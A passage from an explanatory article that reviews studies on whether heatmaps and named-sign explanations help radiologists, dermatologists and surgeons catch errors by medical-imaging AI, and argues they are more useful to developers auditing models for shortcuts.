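In the same paper, heatmaps did help factory workers catch errors. At a Siemens plant, 48 workers inspected photographs of circuit boards for defects. Those with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those without. A likely reason is that a worker can see whether a component is missing from the highlighted spot, whereas a radiologist may look at a faint shadow on an X-ray and still not know whether it is a lesion. If so, heatmaps should be most useful for findings that are easy to confirm once pointed out.

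Senoner and colleagues suggest that heatmaps helped less with the ordinary model in the Michigan study because participants had also seen misleading heatmaps, which may have lowered their trust. But heatmaps also added little in another experiment, which had no deliberately biased predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding SmoothGrad heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

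### Explanations that name what they mark

One possible reason for these weak results is that doctors must work out for themselves what a heatmap has highlighted. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, showed 36 radiologists occlusion maps for 20 lung CT cases and asked them to describe the highlighted areas. In only 5 of 41 areas did everyone who described the area agree on a basic label such as "nodule" or "vessel". This is a strict standard, because a single dissenter breaks the agreement. Average agreement ranged from 50% to 72%, depending on whether the case was benign or malignant and whether the AI had classified it correctly. The radiologists also saw only one slice of each scan, which makes a vessel harder to tell from a nodule.

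In the three cases where the AI had mistaken a benign nodule for cancer, most radiologists called the highlighted areas nodules. They used words that suggest cancer, such as "lobulated", more often than for benign cases the AI had classified correctly, though knowing the AI's verdict may have influenced them. Still, the heatmaps highlighted areas that also looked suspicious to radiologists, so the location of the highlighting gave them little reason to reject the result.

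Adding the missing names does not necessarily solve the problem. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that both names the signs it detects on a skin lesion and outlines where they are. It learned from 3,611 images in which dermatologists had marked signs such as thick branched lines or white structureless areas, and it diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two signs of it. The researchers asked 116 clinicians to diagnose skin lesions first without AI, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with the explanation as well:

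| Measure | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%, but the increases in accuracy and in agreement with wrong diagnoses were not statistically significant. Because everyone saw the explanations last, some of the extra confidence may have come from growing used to the system. Clinicians with more experience examining skin through a dermatoscope tended to benefit slightly more from the explanations, while the group that rarely used one became less accurate.

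An experiment gave 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, simulated AI advice on eight chest X-rays. One group saw a box around the abnormality, and the other saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. When the advice was correct, accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with examples. When it was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with examples, a difference that may be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. Radiologists had drawn the boxes to imitate a very good system, so even a heatmap that always marked the intended place might not protect doctors from bad advice.

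The type of explanation also affects which errors people can find. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) covers a system that assesses a cancer's stage, or how far it has spread. One type of explanation let radiologists check individual lesions, but not how the system used them to determine the stage.

Surgeons, at least, seem to prefer a map of a model's certainty to a saliency heatmap. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, showed 47 neurosurgeons an image from pituitary surgery on which AI had outlined the important structures, with five kinds of extra information. The certainty map had the highest average rating, 4.18 out of 5, and the heatmap had the lowest, 3.62. In a separate ranking, the surgeons did not place the heatmap significantly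 above the outlines alone. One surgeon objected that the heatmap shows where the model is looking, but "not whether it's confident about its predictions".

The displays were mock-ups with invented values on a single still image. Some surgeons complained that the heatmap emphasised obvious structures over the dangerous borders between them, but the researchers had coloured it in by hand, so the complaint is not evidence of what a real heatmap would highlight. The ratings also measure preference, which can differ from usefulness. Similarly, higher trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a 2024 review, found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of seven medical imaging studies.

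### One patient or thousands of images

Heatmaps can help a developer examine a model even when they are nearly useless for judging one patient. Suppose a model flags pneumonia, and the hottest point on the heatmap lies outside the lungs in 30% of wrong flags and 20% of correct ones. A developer who reviews 1,000 of each will find 300 such heatmaps among the wrong flags and 200 among the correct ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance. A doctor reviewing a single flag learns much less. If half of all flags are wrong, a hottest point outside the lungs raises the probability that this one is wrong from 50% to only 60%.

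*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) recommends this kind of audit, in which developers compare the features that contributed most to correct and incorrect predictions. It warns that the two sets may overlap. They did in the three-site study, where there was almost no difference in enrichment even with thousands of flags from the NIH Clinical Center.

Developers should also not assume that a network has become less accurate because its average heatmap has changed. At Stanford, the DenseNet's heatmaps were less concentrated on the chest for five of the six findings that Chapagai and colleagues could compare, and its average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824. In Hanoi, the heatmaps were less concentrated for four of ten findings, but the AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.893. The changes in the heatmaps were a sign only that something differed at the new hospitals.

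Explanations have a better record of exposing shortcuts. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) cites the COVID-19 networks that relied on laterality markers, and a model that predicted deaths in intensive care without using images. A closer look at the intensive care model showed that a visit from a priest was one of its strongest predictors, so its estimates could go wrong if visiting habits changed.

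Developers are much better placed than doctors to make such discoveries. They can look for a cue that recurs across many heatmaps, then edit the images to test whether it affects the score, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers. The clinicians in the Michigan study saw only three cases with biased predictions. Someone who had viewed several hundred such heatmaps would have been much more likely to notice that they kept highlighting the bones. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that researchers should validate models carefully and identify biased behaviour before hospitals start using them.
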